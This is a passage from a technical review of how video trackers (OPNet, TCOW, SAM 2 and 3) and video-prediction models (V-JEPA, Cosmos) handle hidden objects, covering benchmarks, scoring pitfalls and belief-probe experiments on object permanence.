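Between 2020 and 2023, researchers trained networks to output the position of a hidden object directly. Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, argued that occlusion and containment call for different reasoning. To locate a hidden person, a system must keep estimating the person's own movement if they walked behind a bus, but should follow the taxi if they got into one.

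The LA-CATER dataset has about 14,000 computer-generated ten-second videos in which the target is a small golden ball. In each frame, the ball is visible, fully occluded, contained in a stationary object, or carried inside a moving one. The ball is carried in only about 4% of frames.

Their network, OPNet, starts with the boxes from an object detector. One recurrent network, which passes information forward from frame to frame, gives each object a weight to select which one to follow. A second recurrent network takes the selected position and outputs a box for the ball. Shamsian and colleagues trained OPNet only on the ball's true position, without labelling the object covering it. The table gives the average IoU between predicted and true boxes, in per cent.

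| System | Visible | Occluded | Contained | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a hand-written rule | 90.1 | 47.0 | 55.4 | 55.9 |
| Transformer with a recurrent network | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 28.3 |
| OPNet | 88.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 56.0 |
| OPNet, given positions for visible frames only | 89.0 | 81.8 | 69.0 | 27.5 |

Under the hand-written rule, when the ball disappears, the system follows the object nearest to the ball's last known position. OPNet did no better than this rule on carried balls, but it also handled occlusion and containment well, while each of the other systems failed badly in at least one situation. Detector errors held OPNet back. When Shamsian and colleagues supplied the true bounding boxes of the visible objects, OPNet reached 76.4% on carried balls and the rule reached 59.3%.

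The last row of the table shows that a network can score well on occluded objects and still fail on carried ones. OPNet learned the ball's position only from frames in which the ball was visible, much as a child would. Shamsian and colleagues added a penalty for predictions that jumped between frames, which encouraged the network to keep its predicted box where it had last seen the ball. It scored 81.8% on occluded balls but failed when a container carried the ball away. Xie and Alanwar's copied last view also succeeded with stationary balls, because they stayed where they were last seen.

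PermaTrack (2021) moved from coloured blocks to more realistic scenes. According to Van Hoorick and colleagues, it was trained on photorealistic simulation and used a recurrent memory to locate both visible and invisible objects and link them over time. Simulation helps because the software records where every object is, even when it is hidden from the camera.

Van Hoorick and colleagues then tried to address the problem that a hidden object's exact position is often unknowable. For each frame, their 2023 system, TCOW, outputs three masks, which are sets of pixels that belong to an object. The first marks the target, including any part hidden from view, the second marks the object in front of it, and the third marks its outermost container. A system can then be right about which box holds the ball even if it is wrong about where in the box the ball is.

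On new simulated scenes, TCOW's masks for the occluder and the container had an average IoU of about 71% with the true masks. For the target itself, in frames where it was completely hidden, the average was 16.6%. Extending the target's motion at constant velocity gave 15.6%, and leaving its mask in place gave 10.1%, although both of these simple methods were given perfect tracking up to the moment of occlusion. The network had therefore learned to identify what was hiding the target, but was hardly better than constant velocity at locating the target. Training it on visible pixels only reduced its score on hidden targets to 0.1%, so it had learned to locate them from the simulator's see-through labels.

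TCOW did worse on real video, with an IoU of 30 to 35% for occluders and 8 to 12% for containers. It failed on every video in which one bag went inside another, and it did poorly with transparent containers and shuffled identical cups. Containment was harder than occlusion for TCOW, as it was for the infants whom Hespos and Baillargeon tested.

### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 store

The leading trackers now compare each new frame with stored ones. SAM 2, from Meta (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024), is a segmentation model, so it outputs a mask rather than a box. The user marks an object in one frame, and the model finds its mask in the others. An encoder turns each frame into a grid of features. A step called memory attention then compares every position in the grid with the contents of a memory bank and adds information from the entries that match best. A decoder uses the result to produce the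 mask and a score for how likely the object is to be visible. Finally, the model combines the mask with the frame's features and stores the combination in the bank.

The bank keeps the frame that the user marked and, by default, the six most recent frames, which cover a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second. It also holds object pointers, short summaries of the object taken from the decoder. If a ball has been behind a screen for a full second, all six recent frames show the scene without it, and each has a tag indicating that the object was hidden. The marked frame is then the only full view of the ball left in the bank.

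Training does not reward SAM 2 for working out where the ball is during that second. For frames where the object can't be seen, Ravi and colleagues trained only the visibility score and ignored the mask. The correct output for a hidden ball is an empty mask, the same as if the ball had ceased to exist. The recent entries carry information about time, which lets the model represent short-term motion, but they soon drop out of the bank. Ravi and colleagues report that SAM 2 can lose or confuse objects after long occlusions and in crowded scenes, and has trouble with look-alikes such as identical juggling balls. They suggest that an explicit model of motion might help.

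SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, stores only frames it rates as very likely to contain the object, so a long occlusion no longer pushes every recent view of the object out of the memory bank. It also lets the user name a kind of object, such as "yellow school bus", and then finds and follows every example. For this task, SAM 3 returns to much of the classical loop. In each frame it moves its existing masks forward, runs a detector, matches the two sets by IoU, and starts a new track for any detection left over. Every 16 frames it can reset a track from a detection if both have high confidence scores and they overlap by at least 0.8.

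SAM 3 has its own version of the deletion rule. A track gains a point for every frame in which it matches a detection and loses one for every frame in which it doesn't. The model blanks the track's mask whenever the total since its first appearance is below zero. The track stays in the system, so it can recover. But a miss counts the same whether the object is hidden or in plain view, as it would in a tracker with a fixed pD. If a bus is visible for 60 frames and then hidden for 150, its total is −90, and its mask would stay blank for 90 more frames after it reappeared, even if the detector found it in every one.

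SAM 2 tracks each object separately, without sharing information between them. Meta's later *SAM 3.1* uses a shared memory to track many objects together, which makes it about seven times faster with 128 objects. It also outperforms SAM 3 on six of seven video segmentation benchmarks.

### Finding objects again in MOSEv2

*MOSEv2* (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,024 videos in which objects often vanish. About 62% of its objects disappear at some point and 50% come back, compared with 16% and 11% in DAVIS 2017, an older benchmark on which SAM 2 scores about 90%. Each target in MOSEv2 has an average of 13.6 similar-looking objects around it in the first frame.

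The main score averages the overlap between the predicted and true masks with the accuracy of the predicted outline. Ding and colleagues also calculate it separately for stretches when the target is absent (disappearance) and stretches after it returns (reappearance). In their 2025 tests, every tracker that started from a marked object scored between 7.8% and 34.9% on reappearance. The large version of SAM 2 scored 27.1% on reappearance and 64.5% on disappearance. SAMURAI, a variant that adds a classical motion model, scored 34.9% on reappearance but only 52.4% on disappearance, because it more often marked something as the target when the target was absent.

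Video length doesn't explain these low scores. On videos of more than 300 frames, the smaller version of SAM 2 scored 22.7% on reappearance in MOSEv2 and 62.6% in LVOSv2, a benchmark designed for long videos. One likely reason for the gap is that LVOSv2 has about a third as many look-alikes per target as MOSEv2. MOSEv2 also has more bad weather, darkness and cuts between shots, however.

Carion and colleagues report an overall score of 60.3% on MOSEv2 for SAM 3, compared with 47.9% for SAM 2.1, but reappearance remained the weak point in a 2026 competition on the benchmark's test videos. *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, and *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (Gao, Li and Han, 2026) describes the runner-up. Both systems build on SAM 3. The competition used different videos from the 2025 tests, so the scores are not directly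 comparable.

| System, August 2026 | Overall | Disappearance | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS-Agent (first place) | 69.8 | 79.1 | 34.9 |
| Gao and colleagues (second place) | 66.2 | 81.6 | 26.9 |
| SAM 3 without additions | 62.5 | 78.9 | 25.3 |
| Seventh-placed team | 53.3 | 71.8 | 11.9 |

VOS-Agent gets its advantage from better recognition. For targets that look much like their neighbours, a vision-language model (Qwen3.5) writes a description of what sets the target apart, such as a logo or unusual clothing, and uses it to check whether SAM 3 is still following the right one. This raised the reappearance score from 25.3% to 31.2%. A separate tracker for very small targets brought it to 34.9%. Together, the two additions changed the disappearance score by only 0.2 points.

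Gao and colleagues explain why a memory like SAM 3's drifts to look-alikes. Memory attention measures how well a region matches the target's history, but not whether some other object would match that region better. Their system therefore stores similar objects as competitors. If a region's match to the target is T and its match to the competitors is C, the system multiplies the target's influence there by

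g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

where τ sets how sharply the competition works. With τ = 1, a region that matches a competitor better by one unit keeps only 27% of the target's influence. The same mechanism can suppress the real target when it comes back looking faint or different, so the system restores part of the influence after heavy suppression.

Other 2026 entries in MOSE competitions also focus on recognition. *OAMVOS* (2026) always keeps the first marked frame and has a special procedure for small objects that reappear, while *Re-Prompting SAM 3 via Object Retrieval* (2026) searches for the object again and gives SAM 3 a new prompt.

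None of these scores measures object permanence directly. During a disappearance the correct answer is an empty mask, so a program that has kept no information about the target can still get a perfect score. EntitySAM, which has to choose its own targets, scored 96.7% on disappearance and 4.1% on reappearance in the 2025 tests. A high reappearance score is better evidence that a program has kept some information about the object, but a stored picture is enough to achieve it.

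A test of permanence would have to check whether a tracker can locate an object while it is hidden. *BeyondSight* (2026) does this for driving by extending nuScenes, a widely used benchmark that normally scores only the road users that sensors can detect. The extended version adds boxes for those that are present but undetectable, which raises the total from 932,000 to 1.33 million, and allows a larger error in position the longer a road user has been hidden. However, the researchers reconstructed the hidden positions rather than observing them. They assumed physically plausible, roughly continuous motion and left out sudden manoeuvres behind an obstacle. A tracker could therefore do well by making the same assumption, and the benchmark can't show how well it would track a cyclist who turns while hidden behind a lorry.

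## Are models trained to predict video surprised when objects vanish or change?

Some models trained to predict video show surprise when objects vanish or change in simple computer-generated clips. In February 2025, V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by filling in missing parts of videos, gave the impossible clip the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs on one benchmark. In June 2025, on a benchmark with realistic scenes and longer occlusions, the same model scored 54% and its successor 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Unlike a tracker, these models aren't told by a user which object to follow, so their predictions about hidden objects come from the video they trained on.

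### Predicting features instead of pixels

V-JEPA takes clips of 16 frames that cover three seconds and divides each into small blocks, 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep. During training, the software hides several large, overlapping areas for the whole length of the clip. The encoder turns the visible blocks into features, and the predictor fills in the features of the hidden ones. A second encoder, called the target encoder, processes the full clip and supplies the features that the predictor should have produced. If f is the encoder, f′ the target encoder and p the predictor, training reduces the distance

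‖p(f(visible part)) − f′(hidden part)‖₁

which is based on the absolute differences between predicted and actual features. The two encoders could bring this distance to zero by giving every video the same features. To discourage that, training adjusts only the encoder and the predictor directly, and the target encoder's weights follow as a slow running average of the encoder's.

VideoMAEv2 (2023) trains on a similar task but fills in pixels, so it has to predict the exact pattern of leaves in a hidden patch of tree. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out such unpredictable details, but it may also leave out a property that matters, as the outline sorter left out colour.

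The hidden areas stay in the same place from the first frame to the last, so V-JEPA never practises predicting the future. It has to do that only when researchers test it. They give the encoder the first C frames of a short window and have the predictor produce features for the next M. The surprise at time t is

Sₜ = ‖p(f(C frames from t)) − f′(next M frames)‖₁

The window then moves forward by two frames, and the calculation repeats until the end of the clip. The clip's surprise score is the mean or the maximum of the resulting values. The model gets a pair right if the impossible clip has the higher score, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right.

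Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in one clip but not in the other. The numbers here are invented.

| Clip | Empty scene | Ball enters | Ball behind screen | Ball due to reappear | Afterwards | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.532 | 0.62 |
| Impossible | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.548 | 0.62 |

The model gets this pair right when each clip is scored by its mean surprise, but the clips tie when scored by their maximum, because the hardest moment to predict is the ball's arrival, which is in both clips. Real differences can be even smaller. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, the average gap for object permanence on IntPhys was about 0.008, on scores of around 0.56.

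### IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. One of them, IntPhys, uses simulated scenes to test object permanence, continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) and shape constancy. Its paired clips match pixel by pixel except for the violation. The public part has only 60 pairs for each property, but a private test set has 30 times as many videos.

GRASP is also simulated, with about 4,000 videos, and adds tests of colour constancy, gravity, support, solidity, inertia and collision. It is meant for judging one video at a time, so the videos in each pair are less closely matched.

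InfLevel-lab uses about 4,000 real videos to test object permanence, gravity and solidity. The gravity and solidity tests depend on an earlier scene that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it can't use information from that scene.

The largest V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2 and two vision-language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks with V-JEPA's structure. The vision-language models took a different test, in which they saw both clips and had to name the impossible one. Gemini chose neither clip in 10 to 15% of cases, for instance by answering that both were plausible, and these answers counted as errors.

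Garrido and colleagues then trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks on each property. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for each property on which V-JEPA did significantly better.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
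| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Training brought no significant gain over untrained networks for colour constancy, solidity or collision on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel-lab. Scores can be high even without a gain. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports that a V-JEPA of the same size scored 91% and 72% on GRASP's two tests of whether objects keep their appearance. Untrained networks may also do well on those tests. If so, the clips contain some cue that is unrelated to expecting colour to last.

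On the private IntPhys test set, the largest V-JEPA got fewer than 0.3% of pairs wrong for each property, while people got 12.5% wrong for permanence and 30% for continuity. V-JEPA's near-perfect scores depend heavily on having a matched clip to compare with. Judging videos one at a time was much harder. The error rate for single videos is the chance that a random possible video gets a higher surprise score than a random impossible one, so guessing gives 50%. For permanence, the largest V-JEPA had an error rate of 19% and people 24%. When the object vanished behind a screen instead of in plain view, their error rates rose to 28% and 30%, and the smaller V-JEPA's reached 48%. Yet the smaller model got under 2% of the same hidden events wrong when it could compare the two clips of a pair.

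Garrido and colleagues concluded that the key is to predict in a learned feature space, and that predicting pixels falls short. Results for Nvidia's Cosmos cast doubt on the second claim. Its compressed code is designed to rebuild the picture, so Cosmos is closer to a pixel predictor. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) found that Cosmos scored at chance on IntPhys when they compared predicted and actual pixels, but about 85% when they compared the codes. *Back to the Features* used the probability that Cosmos assigned to each actual code, and accuracy rose to 99.5%. Some of the apparent failure of pixel prediction may come from measuring surprise in pixels.

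### How much training does it take?

V-JEPA still did well on IntPhys after large changes to its training. Hiding a random 90% of the blocks, instead of large areas, lowered its score by about 5 points on average, compared with about 20 on ordinary video classification. Hiding the last quarter of the clip as well, which trains the model to predict the future, lowered its IntPhys score slightly. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%.

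The kind of video mattered more. Models trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored almost at chance. Those trained on clips of human activities did better, and those trained on online tutorials did best. The tutorials were also by far the largest collection, at about 15 years of video, so Garrido and colleagues trained models on less of it. With a random 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, accuracy stayed above 70% on every IntPhys property.

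That is less than an infant sees in a month, but the model went through it about 2,000 times, because every model in this comparison processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. Garrido and colleagues take the result as evidence that a system can learn what to expect of objects without built-in knowledge of them. Their experiment supports this for the simple scenes of IntPhys, but the same model did much worse on a harder test.

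### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2 in June 2025 because models had nearly solved the original IntPhys. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds, made with a game engine, and tests four principles: permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. Every test involves occlusion. In some videos one object hides another, and in others the camera moves so that an object goes out of view, as when a person looks away and back.

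Each scene has four videos, as in the original IntPhys. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. A video is physically possible if the ball changes course with the brick there or rolls straight on without it. A model that always gives the higher surprise score to a change of course will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, and score 50%.

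The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a fixed camera before the slash and a moving one after it.

| Viewer | Permanence | Immutability | Continuity | Solidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 / 99 | 97 / 90 | 99 / 94 | 96 / 95 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 60 / 57 | 56 / 59 | 58 / 75 | 46 / 59 |
| V-JEPA | 63 / 68 | 52 / 56 | 50 / 57 | 50 / 52 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 63 / 50 | 55 / 54 | 65 / 54 | 48 / 60 |
| Cosmos | 52 / 41 | 51 / 48 | 54 / 50 | 48 / 55 |
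| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 / 59 | 60 / 64 | 55 / 55 | 56 / 56 |
| GPT-4o | 60 / 59 | 59 / 60 | 55 / 57 | 57 / 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56 / 56 | 57 / 57 | 55 / 55 | 57 / 57 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 54 / 54 | 57 / 54 | 53 / 54 | 51 / 51 |

Most of the models' scores above 50% are weak evidence. Bordes and colleagues tried several settings for each model and reported the best result for each cell, and the cells are small. Permanence with a fixed camera, for example, has only 52 pairs. The best of a dozen independent attempts at guessing on 52 pairs would average about 61%, so V-JEPA's 63% is unremarkable. V-JEPA 2's 75% on continuity is harder to attribute to luck.

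Scores on the held-out part of the benchmark are more reliable, because each model ran on it once, with settings chosen beforehand. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right, or 56%. Random guessing would score at least that well about one time in twenty. People got 92% of these videos right, though they had the harder task of judging videos one at a time instead of in pairs.

Limited memory probably explains part of the gap. V-JEPA did best with windows of under three seconds, which are too short for most of these videos. But longer windows may not be enough. In one scene, Bordes and colleagues gave V-JEPA a window that reached back to before the ball disappeared. Its surprise rose when the ball first rolled into view, but when the ball was due to reappear, its surprise was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. It would take a different kind of experiment to show whether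 the predictor had lost the information about the ball or had stored it without using it.

The surprise score is not the only cause of the poor results. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) instead trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's features to separate possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos. The classifier got 58% right on new scenes, compared with 49% using features from VideoMAE2. V-JEPA 2's features seem to contain only a little of the relevant information in a form that a simple classifier can find.

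In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA models on IntPhys 2. The 128-hour V-JEPA scored 54%, a V-JEPA they trained on video from infants' head cameras scored 50%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 52% with their settings. The surprise curves for possible and impossible clips were so similar that small amounts of noise could determine which had the higher average.

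Later vision-language models have done no better when asked whether a video is plausible. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) found that the largest open models of the time scored at most 52%. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) reported scores between 48% and 50% for Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason-2, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2. Giving the models written physical rules and notes on similar videos raised the best score to 54%. LLaVA-OneVision-2 called nearly every video plausible, which gives about 50% whatever the videos show. Anyone can download these four models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial systems of late 2026 would do.

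### Scoring choices that change the result

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. V-JEPA scored 66% on GRASP in Garrido and colleagues' tests, 73% in *Back to the Features* and 51% in *Time-JEPA* (2026). The three papers group GRASP's tests differently when they average, which may explain some of the difference. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the choice of layer also matters, with V-JEPA 2 doing better on IntPhys when its predictor worked from the encoder's middle layers than from its last ones.

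Garrido and colleagues chose the context length C that gave the best accuracy for each property on the same clips they used to report results. They argue that choosing C this way shows whether a model has the information it needs, and that any clips set aside for the choice would be too similar to the test clips. Nobody adjusts an infant's memory to suit the event. The choice of C made little difference on IntPhys, where the private test set also confirmed the high scores, but it mattered more on GRASP. C was chosen the same way for the untrained networks, so the gap between them and V-JEPA is more informative than V-JEPA's accuracy alone. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces IntPhys-X, a benchmark that removes the problem by having researchers make all such choices on a separate set of clips.

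Mean surprise works well for comparing paired clips, because everything the two clips share cancels out. It works badly for single clips, because a busy scene is hard to predict throughout, even if nothing impossible happens. A possible clip that scored 0.58 at every step would have a higher mean than the impossible clip in the invented example. The maximum captures the most surprising moment, but that moment may just be an object entering the scene. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues reduced such spikes by predicting each window from several context lengths and keeping the lowest surprise. For single videos in the private test set, using the maximum instead of the mean cut the largest V-JEPA's error rate for permanence from 38% to 19%.

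Differences between paired clips can also decide the result, regardless of what the model has learned about objects. *Back to the Features* reports that Cosmos scored 0% on one of GRASP's permanence tests and 97% on another. Random guessing would score about 50% on both. A score of 0% means the possible clip was harder to predict in every pair, perhaps because it contained more motion. A similar difference between clips could explain the 97%.

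Garrido and colleagues met a similar problem when they relabelled InfLevel-lab as if every cup had a bottom, so that models no longer needed the earlier scene. This raised V-JEPA's accuracy, but it also raised the accuracy of untrained networks. In the clips now labelled impossible, the object fell through the cup and bounced on the table, and a bounce is hard to predict even for a model that has learned nothing about cups.

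Xu and Cai measured accuracy using only the prediction error at the place and time of the violation. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 remained fairly accurate in tests where an object changed its appearance, so the change itself seems to have raised their prediction error. But the V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues trained on infants' head-camera video fell from about 80% to 54% on continuity tests, so most of its apparent success came from errors elsewhere in the video.

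Even when a model's error rises at an impossible event, it may reflect the kind of movement rather than its impossibility. Hristov and colleagues tested this with a sphere that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the sphere either stops at the height of the platform, which is possible only with the platform, or keeps falling, which is possible only with the gap. The largest V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error for stopping in both cases. The gap result alone would suggest that the model had learned that objects need support, while the platform result alone would suggest that it predicts solid objects will pass through each other. Bogartz and colleagues raised a similar objection to the drawbridge experiment with infants.

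A robot or a video checker would usually have no matched clip to compare with, so it would need a fixed surprise threshold for calling an event impossible. Hristov and colleagues set such a threshold on separate scenes and applied it to the falling spheres. Surprise exceeded the threshold in 69% of the possible clips, including every clip in which the sphere landed on the platform and stayed there, so these were wrongly labelled impossible.

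## Does a model that registers an impossible event remember the hidden object?

A model can register an impossible event without remembering the hidden object. In tests that Xie and Alanwar published in October 2026, V-JEPA 2 gave the impossible clip the higher surprise score in 84% of IntPhys pairs. But about a quarter of a second after they hid a moving ball from the same model, its prediction was closer to an empty scene. Both results are possible because the benchmark requires little memory. V-JEPA 2 received two frames at a time, covering about a quarter of a second, and predicted the next 1.9 seconds. A prediction that started while the ball was hidden could not use the earlier frames that showed it.

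### Reading the prediction instead of the error

Hristov and colleagues found another reason to be careful with surprise scores. They compared videos of physical interactions with versions that repeat a single frame throughout. Nothing can vanish or change in a frozen video, yet V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher for the frozen versions. Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks. Its error rose with the amount of movement and, after accounting for movement, had no connection with the moments that people rated as surprising.

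They therefore built a test that examines the prediction itself, which they call a belief probe. It has four steps.

1. The researchers draw two versions of a scene in which a ball moves along a row. At a chosen moment, the ball carries on in one version and vanishes in the other. The two videos are identical until then, and afterwards differ only in a strip along the ball's path.
2. They remove the strip from that moment on and give the rest of the video to the encoder.
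3. The predictor, whose weights stay fixed, fills in features for the missing strip.
4. The encoder also processes both complete videos, which gives the features of the strip with and without the ball. The researchers check which set is closer to the prediction at the place where the ball should be.

The visible part is the same in both versions, so the prediction can include the ball only if the predictor uses the earlier frames. In this basic test, the software withholds the strip, and nothing in the picture covers the ball. Unlike in V-JEPA 2's training, the software starts withholding the strip only partway through the clip.

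The result for one scene is a signed distance:

e = (distance to absent − distance to present) / (distance between the two worlds)

Suppose the prediction is 0.52 from the world without the ball and 0.48 from the world with it, and the two worlds are 0.40 apart. Then e = (0.52 − 0.48)/0.40 = 0.10. This barely counts as "present", since a prediction that exactly matched the world with the ball would have an e of 1. Both distances are larger than the gap between the worlds, so the prediction must also contain errors unrelated to the ball, which push e towards zero.

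Xie and Alanwar repeated the test on 60 scenes and counted how often the prediction was closer to "present". Random choices would give 50%, but a model without memory should score near zero, because it would fill the strip with background. They also ran a control in which they never drew a ball, to measure each model's bias.

### Moving and stationary balls

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes: large, huge and giant. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the prediction was closer to "present", grouped by how long the ball had been out of sight.

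| Ball | Model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Large | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving | Huge | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving | Giant | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Moving | Huge, no ball drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary | Large | 95 | 25 | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| Stationary | Huge | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 35 |
| Stationary | Giant | 100 | 12 | 27 | 3 | 25 |
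| Stationary | Huge, no ball drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

All three model sizes lost track of the moving ball almost immediately. Their high scores at 0 seconds are partly due to a bias toward answering "present", since the huge model gave that answer in 30% of scenes that never had a moving ball. The models kept track of a stationary ball for longer, but from 0.53 seconds on, the huge model did so in only 41% of scenes on average, and the other two in 16% and 13%. The baseline described earlier, which copies the last view, does much better.

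The result depends on how the test hides the ball. V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of each clip, whereas the basic test leaves most of the picture visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a version closer to training, hiding one block in every frame and a random 90% of most of the remaining picture. The ball was visible for 2.1 seconds before it entered the block. The huge model now kept it in 87 to 100% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, while the large and giant models still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

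One possible explanation is that the predictor fills a gap using whatever surrounds it at the same instant, and uses the past only when those surroundings provide little information. This fits another experiment, in which the ball became visible again in the last four frames and the huge model's prediction changed only in the step just before, from 0% to 15% "present". But Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis, partly because training other predictors with the same kind of mask gave them a longer memory.

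The predictions also contain a weak trace of the ball that the percentages don't show. On a scale where 0 is the world without the ball and 1 is the world with it, the huge model's prediction for a moving ball scored 0.43 after 0.53 seconds and 0.33 after 2.93 seconds. When there had never been a ball, it scored 0.14 and 0.13. The scores were almost as low when the ball had rolled out of the picture, so the trace depends on the ball having headed into the hidden strip. The prediction counts as "absent" because it stays below 0.5. A robot that acted on the closest match would treat the ball as gone, although a more sensitive reading of the prediction might still detect it.

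### A ball inside a box

In the containment version, an opaque box closes over the ball, moves or stays still, and later opens. When the box moved, the huge model's prediction for its inside was closer to "ball" in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. The share was not much higher when the box stayed still, at most 17%.

The encoder's features still contained information about the hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple classifier on these features, and it detected a visible ball every time. For a closed box, such a classifier detected whether a ball was inside from the box's own features, with 91 to 100% accuracy over 3.5 seconds. But when they applied a classifier trained on the encoder's features to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

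The encoder processes the whole window at once, so its features for the closed box can draw directly on frames that show the ball going in. They therefore don't show that the encoder remembers the ball from one moment to the next. A new classifier trained on the predictor's output could tell scenes with a ball in the box from the controls with at least 99% accuracy, so the earlier events do affect the prediction. But they don't produce the features that normally indicate a ball in that place.

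The encoder itself loses information about a hidden object in videos of real hands. Xie and Alanwar added a computer-drawn coin to videos of open palms that then closed. A classifier could detect the coin from the encoder's features for the hand with 75 to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59% once it had closed. The finding that the encoder keeps the information but the predictor fails to use it may therefore hold only for simple drawn scenes.

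### VideoMAE and Cosmos

VideoMAE fills in missing pixels, so Xie and Alanwar compared its reconstruction of the strip with the pixels of the two worlds. The large version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds and mostly failed with smaller ones, while the base versions kept almost nothing.

Cosmos-Predict1 predicts each piece of a compressed video from the pieces before it. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to a ball, relative to an empty space, when the box opened. They subtracted the same measure for a control in which the ball left the picture just as the box closed. A positive difference means that seeing the ball enter the box raised the model's relative probability of a ball when the box opened.

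| Box | Time hidden | Average difference (log units) | Scenes with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 s | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | −10.3 | 23% |

Cosmos therefore remembered a ball in a stationary box, but showed no sign of expecting the ball to travel with a moving one. The control with the departing ball shows that Cosmos expected a ball somewhere in the scene, but not specifically in the box. Without that control, the moving box would also have looked like a success, because the result against a box that had never contained a ball was +20.1 after 1.07 seconds. OPNet had a similar weakness when it learned only from frames with a visible ball.

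The Cosmos results come from 30 scenes per condition, at a lower resolution than Nvidia used in training. The negative values for the moving box also remain unexplained.

### Higher scores without better memory

Xie and Alanwar next trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted a ball in a moving box rose from 5% to 100%, even after 2.9 seconds, while the controls stayed at zero. The huge model's IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. The model may have done better on the benchmark because it had learned to remember hidden objects.

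Three further training sets show why that conclusion would be wrong. They used the same drawing software, but the predictor never had to fill in the inside of an opened box. In one set, objects moved steadily, and in another, nothing moved. In the third, the objects jumped to random positions in every frame, so only the background persisted. The table gives percentages for the huge model.

| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise over several context lengths | Moving ball kept after 1.07 s | Ball kept in a closed box |
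|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 | 17 or less |
| Steady movement | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 | 30 or less |
| No movement | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 | 30 or less |
| Random jumps | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 | 30 or less |

Training on steady movement raised the benchmark score as much as training on containers, but the model still lost track of the ball in the box. Even training on scenes in which objects never persisted raised the score by 4.5 points, probably because the predictor adapted to simple computer graphics. The models also rank differently on the benchmark than on the memory measure. With two context frames, training without movement produced about the same IntPhys score as training with movement, but the worst memory for a moving ball. When Xie and Alanwar changed how they combined the surprise scores, the models' order on the benchmark changed too.

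A model can also gain memory while its benchmark score falls. Xie and Alanwar trained both the encoder and the predictor on closing hands that held a coin, had held one until just before they closed, or had never held one. An earlier version, trained on only the first and last cases, had learned a shortcut and predicted a coin even after someone had taken it away. The new version got all three cases right on eight hands it had not seen in training, and did nearly as well on four more from two new people. However, its IntPhys score fell sharply, to between 27% and 31%, which is well below chance. The coin test is too small to measure how good the new memory is.

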